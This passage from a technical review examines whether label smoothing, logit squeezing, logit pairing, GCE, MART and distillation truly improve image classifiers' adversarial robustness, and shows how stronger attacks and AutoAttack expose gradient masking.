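Fu and colleagues tested label smoothing without noise, using a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. Resistance to PGD peaked at α = 0.9 across a range of smoothing factors. They compared the α = 0.9 network with an adversarially trained one at ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Smoothed | Adversarially trained |
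|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 73.15% | 51.14% |
| PGD, 20 steps, margin loss | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| Each wrong class in turn, 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| Output-diversified starts, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD images made on an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

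A single FGSM step did more damage than 20 or 40 steps of PGD, which suggests that the first six rows may overstate label smoothing's large advantage over adversarial training. In these tests, each step of a $k$-step PGD attack had size $2\varepsilon/k$, so longer attacks took smaller steps. These smaller steps seem to have left the search stuck near its starting point.

The better attacks removed almost all of the apparent robustness, so at least 67 points of the FGSM accuracy did not reflect real robustness. Fu and colleagues label the Auto-PGD result "AA", for AutoAttack, but they ran only one of AutoAttack's four attacks. The adversarially trained network's accuracy varied by no more than four points across all the iterative white-box attacks.

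The transfer result matters most in practice because the attacker does not need to know anything about the smoothed network. They can train an ordinary network, run PGD on it and fool the smoothed network on more than 90% of images. FGSM examples made on the ordinary network also lowered the smoothed network's accuracy further than white-box FGSM did, to 50.31%.

Shafahi and colleagues reported over 73% accuracy for label smoothing with noise on CIFAR-10 adversarial images transferred from another network, better than adversarial training. But they made those images on an adversarially trained network, and noise had greatly improved transfer results on MNIST. Either difference could explain the gap. An ordinary network seems a more natural source of attack images for testing a defence that never trains on them.

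Fu and colleagues also ran the original C&W attack, counting a success only if the change to the image had a Euclidean length of at most 140/255. The smoothed network's accuracy was 37.83% when the search began at the original image and 8.49% when it began at a black image. The adversarially trained network's accuracy changed by only one percentage point. The smoothed network's gradients are evidently much less useful to the attack around the original image than further away.

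They nevertheless recommend label smoothing where someone needs a low level of defence quickly, since it takes almost no extra work and blocks many common attacks. That recommendation seems too generous, because the smoothed network blocks only badly tuned white-box attacks, and an attacker without access to it can do better with adversarial images made using an ordinary network.

### Squeezing against longer attacks

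Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues retrained networks with logit squeezing and with pairing of unrelated images, both with Gaussian noise (*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, 2018). They searched over PGD's step size and number of steps, then repeated the attack with the most effective settings from many random starts. Each test used 1,000 images.

On MNIST, the budget was 76.5/255, or ε = 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. The first attack took the usual 40 steps of 2.55/255. The second took 200 steps of 50/255, each long enough to cross about a third of the allowed box. On CIFAR-10, the budget was 16/255, twice the usual size, and the attack went from 10 steps of 2/255 to 400 steps of 4/255.

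| Training | MNIST: usual PGD | More, larger steps | 10,000 restarts | CIFAR-10: usual PGD | More, larger steps | 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pairing unrelated images | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

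On MNIST, the strongest attack lowered the squeezed network's accuracy by 65.6 points and the adversarially trained network's by 7.2. The CIFAR-10 results are less one-sided because the adversarially trained network, a small ResNet-20 attacked with a large budget, also lost more than half of its accuracy. Still, squeezing appeared to beat adversarial training by 11 points under the usual attack but was five points behind under the strongest one.

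The restarts helped because only a few starting points led to an adversarial example. Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss from 10,000 starts on individual images and found several images where few starts reached a high loss.

The network trained with logit squeezing kept 54.1% accuracy on MNIST and 13.6% on CIFAR-10 under SPSA, a gradient-free attack. Those figures greatly overstate its robustness, so a gradient-free attack doesn't necessarily expose this kind of false robustness. SPSA uses small random changes near the current image and can get stuck in the same places as PGD.

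These tests don't measure the true accuracy of the networks that Shafahi and colleagues trained, which used stronger squeezing and were attacked at only 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For those networks, 40.94% remains an upper bound. The squeezed network also kept a few per cent accuracy on MNIST after 10,000 restarts, while the ordinary network had none. Some of that robustness may be real, and noise alone could be the cause.

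### Pairing an image with its attacked version

Adversarial logit pairing, the main method in the paper by Kannan and colleagues, pairs each training image with an attacked copy of itself. If $\tilde{x}$ is the attacked copy of $x$, the extra loss is

$$\lambda\,\lVert z(x) - z(\tilde{x})\rVert_2^2$$

Adversarial logit pairing needs new adversarial examples throughout training, so it is related to adversarial training and is not a low-compute substitute for it. On ImageNet at ε = 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks of up to ten steps, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without pairing.

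Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced this accuracy to 0.6% on the released model. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 caused a large drop. Their final attack, which ran for up to 1,000 steps, made the network output the attacker's randomly chosen class on 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

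Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. The 0.6% result therefore shows that the released model is not robust. It also casts serious doubt on the original claim but does not test it directly.

Engstrom and colleagues note that the method differs from standard adversarial training in two ways. It keeps a classification loss on unattacked images, and it trains on targeted attacks, which don't seek the highest loss on the correct class. Their plots show that pairing sometimes lowers the loss close to the image and makes the surrounding loss surface bumpier. PGD needed more steps on this bumpier surface but still succeeded.

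Mosbach and colleagues obtained more mixed results:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss on unattacked images, with pairing | 88.9% | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Half attacked images | 88.2% | 7.3% | 9.4% |
| Half attacked images, with pairing | 89.9% | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| All attacked images | 88.0% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| All attacked images, with pairing | 85.7% | 6.4% | 16.5% |

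These are accuracies under their strongest PGD attack, which was targeted on Tiny ImageNet and untargeted on the other two datasets. Pairing helped when half the training images were attacked, but had little effect or did slight harm when all of them were. The accuracy of a different released model that Kannan and colleagues had fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet fell from 31.8% under ordinary PGD to 3.6%.

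The gains of three or four points could be real, since pairing trains the model on attacked images, which can move its decision boundaries. But Mosbach and colleagues say they can't tell whether the extra accuracy comes from actual robustness or just from a loss surface that is harder for PGD to search.

### Why do the attacks get stuck?

Softmax saturation can't explain the smoothed network's resistance to PGD, because smoothing kept the leads far too small for rounding to matter.

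Averaging over equally likely wrong classes isn't the main cause either. The margin loss avoids this averaging by following one class at a time, yet it left accuracy at 74.10%, almost the same as cross-entropy. Targeting each wrong class in turn worked better, but much less well than diversifying the starting points. Flattened wrong classes may therefore come with another gradient defect, and the same could be true of COT and GCE.

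Mosbach and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to a distorted loss surface. They plotted the loss around images along two random directions and found that logit squeezing and logit pairing could produce many local maxima. A gradient attack climbs to the nearest maximum and stops, even if a higher one within the allowed perturbation range is an adversarial example. Larger steps and restarts both worked against these defenses because larger steps can jump over a small maximum and restarts may begin on the slope of a higher one.

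Shafahi and colleagues drew similar plots for eight images and a squeezed CIFAR-10 network and saw no such distortion. Each plot showed only two directions in a 3,072-dimensional space, so their smoothness is weak evidence that PGD will find the strongest attack. Accuracy kept dropping up to 1,000 steps, which suggests that PGD didn't find it quickly.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a more specific cause. The margin loss combines the largest wrong logit, which the attacker wants to raise, with the correct logit, which the attacker wants to lower. The gradients of these two terms can point in opposite directions, and the larger gradient then determines the direction of the attack.

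In their example, the input is a single number, starting at 0, and the attacker can move it by up to 2 in either direction. Moving up lowers the correct logit quickly at first, so an attack using the margin loss moves to +2, where the prediction is still correct. Moving down raises the wrong logit, which exceeds the correct one at −2. An attack that ignored the correct logit would have moved down and succeeded.

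Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance using only the pixel values where the two gradients have opposite signs. They add up the size of the combined gradient over the values where the wrong logit's part is larger in magnitude, do the same where the correct logit's part is larger, and divide the bigger total by the smaller. Suppose that on four pixel values the wrong logit's part is (1, −1, 2, −1) and the correct logit's part is (−3, 4, −1, −2). The fourth value doesn't count because the signs agree. The correct logit's part is larger on the first two, which gives a total of 2 + 3 = 5, and the wrong logit's part is larger on the third, which gives a total of 1, so the ratio is 5.

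They argue that label smoothing raises this ratio by making the wrong-class logits uniform. A class's logit is then supposed to take about the same value on every image outside that class, so its gradient on those images tends to be small. The attack therefore depends mainly on the correct logit's gradient.

Their experiment supports at least part of this. They trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, and smoothing immediately raised the imbalance ratio. Their attack, margin decomposition, uses one part of the margin loss for the first 20 steps and both parts for the next 80. The part it uses first alternates between restarts.

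| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Label smoothing | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |

Label smoothing gained almost 22 points under FGSM, more than COT did on any architecture, but the true gain at this budget was zero. An FGSM improvement of that size is therefore no evidence of robustness, though this doesn't show that COT's true gain was also zero.

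However, imbalance alone can't misdirect an attack on one class. If the logits were linear, the combined gradient would give the best direction no matter how unequal its two parts were. In the one-dimensional example, the attack fails because the correct logit falls steeply near the starting point and then stops falling. Imbalanced gradients are therefore better understood as one way a curved loss surface can mislead an attack than as an alternative to the distorted surface Mosbach and colleagues describe.

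The ratio also predicts robustness poorly. Ma and colleagues found that one adversarially trained network had a higher ratio than another but was 11 points more accurate under their attack. They note that the imbalance can fade after a few attack steps, so its value at the original image may not matter much. Fu and colleagues, commenting on an earlier version of the paper, considered imbalance too simple an explanation but said they had not found the underlying reason themselves.

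None of these researchers explain why training on flatter targets should bend the surface around an image. The effect of smoothing strength is also unclear. On MNIST, Goibert and Dohmatob got the most resistance to BIM with α = 0.005, whereas Fu and colleagues needed a factor above 0.3 on CIFAR-10 before PGD began to fail badly. Different architectures and attack settings could account for this, but no experiment varies them one at a time.

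### Later studies

*DeepTrust* (2025) found a small benefit from label smoothing in software that detects malicious Android apps. Light smoothing, with a factor of 0.1 or 0.2, improved detection when an attacker altered the features the detector reads. Heavy smoothing made detection worse. The smoothed and ordinary networks had the same architecture, starting weights and training settings, so the labels were the only difference.

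But the smoothed targets came from a random forest, a separate classifier made of many decision trees, rather than from an equal split between classes. The network was partly learning the forest's predictions for each app, which makes the method closer to distillation than to ordinary label smoothing. With only two classes, malicious and harmless, each app has just one wrong class, so the benefit can't come from evening out confidence across wrong classes.

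Other recent work uses label smoothing within adversarial training. For example, *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proposes smoothing the labels of difficult images more. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that softer labels help adversarial training, though researchers still lack a unified explanation of why.

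## Does suppressing wrong classes help on top of adversarial training?

Suppressing the wrong classes seems to add at most about one percentage point to the robust accuracy from adversarial training. The gains reported for GCE are even smaller and could easily be due to chance. Label smoothing may help a little, but combining it with one-step adversarial training can produce severe gradient masking.

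### Where the loss can enter

Adversarial training looks for network weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, often ten steps of PGD. The outer minimisation updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image. Most methods use cross-entropy for both, but the losses can differ. Changing the inner loss gives the network different attacked images to train on, whereas the outer loss affects what it learns from them.

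Changing the inner loss, which is used to generate adversarial examples during training, can raise accuracy under one attack but lower it under stronger ones. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 with several inner losses and kept cross-entropy as the outer loss. Switching the inner loss to the margin loss raised accuracy under 40-step PGD from 53.87% to 54.72%. Under a stronger set of attacks, accuracy fell from 50.80% to 48.79%, which the researchers take as a sign of gradient masking.

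The margin loss works well for testing a network but caused problems as the inner loss in training. GCE would probably be a worse inner loss, because it can rate an attack that leaves the prediction correct as more successful than one that makes it wrong. Chen and colleagues sensibly used GCE only as the outer loss. Their stated reason was that PGD on cross-entropy provably finds the best examples available to any gradient-based attack, though Mądry and colleagues had only conjectured something like this.

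### GCE as the outer loss

Chen and colleagues trained a LeNet-5 on MNIST and a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, then attacked them with PGD on the cross-entropy loss, using 100 steps for MNIST and 40 for CIFAR-10. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1.

| Test | Cross-entropy outside | GCE outside | Gain in points | Extra images correct, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 83.67% | 83.85% | 0.18 | 18 |
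| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.04 | 41.50% | 41.57% | 0.07 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.08 | 12.93% | 13.16% | 0.23 | 23 |

They call this a "noticeable robustness gain", but they don't report how much the results vary between training runs. Gowal and colleagues provide a rough estimate of this variation. They trained one adversarial baseline ten times and got 50.80 ± 0.23%. If the 0.23 is a standard deviation, the difference between two runs of the same method has a standard deviation of 0.33 points, which is larger than any of GCE's gains. With that much variation, it would take about 8 runs of each method for a gain of 0.23 points to reach twice its standard error, and about 86 runs of each for a gain of 0.07 points.

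ResNet-56's results may vary more or less than those of the larger network in that experiment. All three differences favour GCE, but this adds little evidence because the two CIFAR-10 rows probably come from the same pair of networks.

Ordinary training settings matter far more than GCE. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) raised weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, from 0.0001 to 0.0005. This increased a WideResNet-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. Chen and colleagues used 0.0001 when they trained their ResNet-56 without adversarial training. If they also used it for adversarial training, a higher weight decay might have helped much more than GCE did.

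### MART penalises the strongest wrong class

GCE's guiding factor weakens training on images the network gets wrong. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) introduces Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training (MART), which instead strengthens training on those images.

Wang and colleagues began with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 13% of its training images even without an attack. They retrained it without perturbing those images, and robustness fell sharply. Leaving an equally large set of correctly classified images unperturbed made little difference. They therefore designed a loss that works harder on misclassified images. Writing $\hat{x}$ for the attacked version of $x$, it is

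$$-\ln p_y(\hat{x}) \;-\; \ln\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\hat{x})\Big) \;+\; \lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(\hat{x})\big)$$

The first term is cross-entropy, and the second penalises the probability of the most likely wrong class. Together they are called "boosted cross-entropy". The last term contains a KL divergence, which measures how much the prediction on the attacked image differs from the prediction on the original. This term's weight is largest when the network gives the correct class a low probability on the original image.

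If the strongest wrong class has probability $p_m$, cross-entropy pushes its logit down at a rate of $p_m$, and boosted cross-entropy doubles that to $2p_m$. The effect is easiest to see on an image that the attack has just pushed over the boundary. Suppose an attacked horse photograph gets 0.40 for horse, 0.50 for dog and 0.05 each for cat and ship. This is how each outer loss moves the logits, per unit of step size:

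| Outer loss | Horse | Dog | Cat | Ship | Change in horse's lead over dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.600 | −0.500 | −0.050 | −0.050 | +1.10 |
| Smoothed cross-entropy, factor 0.1 | +0.525 | −0.475 | −0.025 | −0.025 | +1.00 |
| GCE, α = 1/3 | +0.076 | −0.278 | +0.101 | +0.101 | +0.35 |
| Boosted cross-entropy | +1.000 | −1.000 | 0 | 0 | +2.00 |

GCE raises cat and ship faster than it raises horse, so a larger learning rate wouldn't turn it into cross-entropy. Boosted cross-entropy targets only the two classes that decide the prediction and isn't designed to equalise the others. Of the losses here, it best fits the original argument for COT, that no wrong class should be strong enough to challenge the correct one.

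### MART under stronger attacks

In the first results, MART raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 47.55% to 55.57% at ε = 8/255. Wang and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. They found that PGD was stronger than FGSM, white-box attacks were stronger than transfer attacks, and the gradient-free attack SPSA was no stronger than PGD.

MART passed those checks, but its lead over other methods shrank or disappeared under better attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists AutoAttack results for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with MART and 500,000 extra images. The next table compares this model with one trained using robust self-training (RST), an earlier method, with the same architecture and extra images.

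| Method | 20-step PGD, MART paper | AutoAttack, RobustBench |
|---|---|---|
| RST | 63.10% | 59.53% |
| MART | 65.04% | 56.29% |

MART was 1.9 points ahead under PGD and 3.2 behind under AutoAttack. The two MART figures may come from different training runs, since the network's accuracy on unattacked images is 86.30% in the paper and 87.50% on the leaderboard. But Gowal and colleagues saw the same problem in networks they trained themselves. In the worst case, a large MART network's accuracy fell from 71.08% under 20-step PGD to 60.63% under their stronger attacks.

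Their retrained networks also give the fairest estimate of MART's benefit. Without extra images, MART had 51.93% robust accuracy, compared with 50.80% for standard adversarial training. With extra images, MART had 58.25%, compared with 58.41%. The 1.1-point gain without extra images is too large to be run-to-run variation alone, even allowing for their comparison of the better of two MART runs with the average of ten baseline runs. In that setting, MART also lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about four points.

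It is unclear how much of that gain came from penalising the wrong class. TRADES, which has a similar penalty on prediction differences but no wrong-class term, scored 51.91% in the same setting. Wang and colleagues found that replacing boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy made MART clearly less robust, but they measured this with 20-step PGD, which overstates MART's robustness.

### Moderate smoothing may help slightly

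Label smoothing gives little protection by itself. It serves a different purpose in adversarial training, because the attacked images already push the decision boundaries outward. Pang and colleagues tested five smoothing factors on two CIFAR-10 networks, and Gowal and colleagues tested some of the same factors on a third. The figures below are for ε = 8/255. The first two columns use AutoAttack, and the last uses a similar set of strong attacks.

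| Smoothing factor | ResNet-18 (Pang) | WideResNet-34-10 (Pang) | WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.51% | 52.19% | 50.80% |
| 0.1 | 48.76% | 52.74% | 50.26% |
| 0.2 | 49.20% | 53.00% | 51.25% |
| 0.3 | 49.24% | 52.70% | – |
| 0.4 | 48.83% | 52.71% | – |

Pang and colleagues conclude that mild smoothing improves robustness by 0.5 to 1 point and that too much can reduce it. Raising the smoothing from 0.3 to 0.4 lowered the ResNet-18's robustness by 0.41 points, but the model was still more robust than with no smoothing.

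All eight of their smoothed networks beat the matching unsmoothed one under AutoAttack. Seven also did better under RayS, an attack that uses only the network's predicted labels and so isn't affected by misleading gradients. A small real gain is therefore plausible, but it may not carry over to larger networks. On a WideResNet-34-20 with a smoother activation function, a factor of 0.1 added 0.02 points and a factor of 0.2 subtracted 0.25.

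Gowal and colleagues found no clear pattern. Their five smoothed networks, including three with smaller smoothing factors that the table leaves out, averaged 50.84%, almost exactly the unsmoothed figure.

They also tried smoothing only the pseudo-labels, which a separate classifier had guessed for 500,000 extra images. All five smoothing factors gave lower robust accuracy, between 57.65% and 58.10%, compared with 58.41 ± 0.25% without smoothing. This is unexpected, because some of the pseudo-labels are wrong and softer targets ought to help with that. The individual differences are small, but it would be a little surprising for all five to be negative by chance.

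### A smoothed network built to mislead PGD

In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) built Mask-AT, a training method that combines smoothing with one-step attacks. It adds random noise of up to 6ε to each pixel, takes an FGSM step, and moves the result back inside the ε box. The network then trains on this image with a target of 0.25 for the correct class.

Without smoothing, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. With heavy smoothing it had about 75%.

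Mask-AT adds so much noise that the attack has little effect on the final pixel values. If the FGSM step has size ε, the gradient can affect a pixel's final value only where the noise is smaller than 2ε, which is a third of the time. Otherwise, the noise alone determines which edge of the box the value ends up on. Mask-AT is therefore closer to Shafahi and colleagues' combination of noise and smoothing than to real adversarial training.

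To expose the masking, Naseer and colleagues added a second network with reliable gradients. Their guided attack pushes the target network's logits towards those of the second network and away from the target's output on the original image. The table shows results for WideResNets at ε = 8/255. Feature Scattering is a published defence that also uses heavy smoothing.

| Network | 100-step PGD | Guided attack |
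|---|---|---|
| Mask-AT, CIFAR-10 | 72.9% | 29.7% |
| Mask-AT, CIFAR-100 | 39.5% | 1.6% |
| Feature Scattering, CIFAR-10 | 68.6% | 40.9% |
| Feature Scattering, CIFAR-100 | 42.0% | 1.1% |

AutoAttack lowers the CIFAR-10 Feature Scattering network further, to 36.64% on RobustBench.

When Naseer and colleagues trained with ten attack steps instead of one, most of the masking disappeared. They warn that heavy smoothing can still reduce true robustness, and cite a TRADES network whose accuracy under the guided attack fell from 52.8% to 51.9%. But in their other five comparisons, across two training methods and three datasets, the smoothed network did better by 0.3 to 0.9 points.

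Their theoretical explanation, that smoothing always makes the training gradients smaller, doesn't hold in general. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that class's logit has size 0.01 with an ordinary label and 0.49 with a smoothed target of 0.5.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks trained on FGSM images can also fail without smoothing, through catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist FGSM almost perfectly while its accuracy under PGD collapses, sometimes to nearly zero within one pass through the training data.

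This can happen because FGSM training checks only one point in each image's box. Suppose horse leads dog by 1.0 at the original image, trails by 0.5 halfway through the FGSM step, and leads by 1.5 at the end. FGSM jumps straight to the end and misses the adversarial example in the middle, which PGD finds by taking smaller steps. Training on the endpoint does little to correct the middle, because the loss at the endpoint is already low.

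This network would appear robust in an FGSM test at the full budget, but the attack would succeed at half the budget, so testing several values of ε can reveal the problem. Tramèr and colleagues exposed a similar defect in an Inception network by adding a random step before the gradient step.

Catastrophic overfitting can't explain COT's original FGSM result, because COT training used no attacked images. But if COT or GCE were added to FGSM training, catastrophic overfitting would be a second, separate reason the network's FGSM score could be misleading.

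One-step training can still work if done carefully. Pang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 using FGSM from a random starting point, and it reached 44.06% accuracy under AutoAttack. Smoothing of 0.1 raised that to 44.50%, with no sign of the masking seen in Mask-AT. The same architecture reached 52.19% with ten-step PGD training.

Gowal and colleagues got 33.48% with one-step training, 47.75% with two steps and 50.80% with ten. They kept the version of each network that did best under PGD during training, so the one-step figure may come from before a collapse.

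### Soft labels from a teacher

Recent work on soft labels mostly uses distillation from a teacher network. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* gives the usual outer loss for an attacked image $\hat{x}$:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\hat{x}),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\hat{x})/T,\;f_0(\hat{x})/T\big)$$

Here $f_0$ is the teacher and $T$ is the temperature. Like smoothing, this lowers the target for the correct class, but it lets the wrong classes have different targets. For a photograph of a horse, a teacher might assign 0.15 to dog and 0.01 to ship. The paper argues that robust networks depend partly on features that several classes share, and that soft labels help to preserve them. If so, giving dog and ship equal targets could discard useful information.

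Distillation seems to help more than smoothing. On RobustBench, low-temperature distillation (2021) reached 57.71% with a WideResNet-34-20. The best network from Pang and colleagues reached 54.39% with the same architecture, though the two differ in more than their labels.

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) introduces SAAD, a distillation method that gives more weight to attacked images that also fool the teacher network. SAAD had higher AutoAttack accuracy than conventional adversarial training and earlier distillation methods in every setting tested. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 learned from a much larger WideResNet-70-16, so SAAD's advantage over conventional adversarial training reflects help from a stronger network as well as softer labels.

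The same paper links overconfident teachers to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on new ones. This develops more slowly than catastrophic overfitting and also affects PGD training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tested whether memorisation causes it by shuffling the labels of a group of training images from which the network could learn nothing general. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on those images, and its robust accuracy on test images declined just as it did with correct labels.

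Softer labels may therefore help by making the network less likely to memorise such images. That would fit *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, which smooths the labels of difficult images more. If so, the benefit would come from lower confidence rather than from giving the wrong classes equal probability.

### How large are these effects?

The next table compares methods that suppress wrong-class confidence with other changes to training. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of about 8/255, under AutoAttack or the similar set of attacks that Gowal and colleagues used.

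| Change | Before | After | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training instead of ordinary training (RobustBench) | 0.0% | 44.04% | +44.0 |
| 500,000 extra images (Gowal) | 50.80% | 58.41% | +7.6 |
| Higher weight decay (Pang) | 46.43% | 52.19% | +5.8 |
| MART, no extra images (Gowal) | 50.80% | 51.93% | +1.1 |
| Best smoothing factor, WideResNet-34-10 (Pang) | 52.19% | 53.00% | +0.8 |
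| MART, with extra images (Gowal) | 58.41% | 58.25% | −0.2 |

The first row compares two slightly different architectures, but the difference hardly matters when the gap is 44 points. In April 2026, the top RobustBench entry had 73.71% robust accuracy. It was a larger network, adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic images. The leaderboard had no COT or GCE networks, with or without adversarial training.
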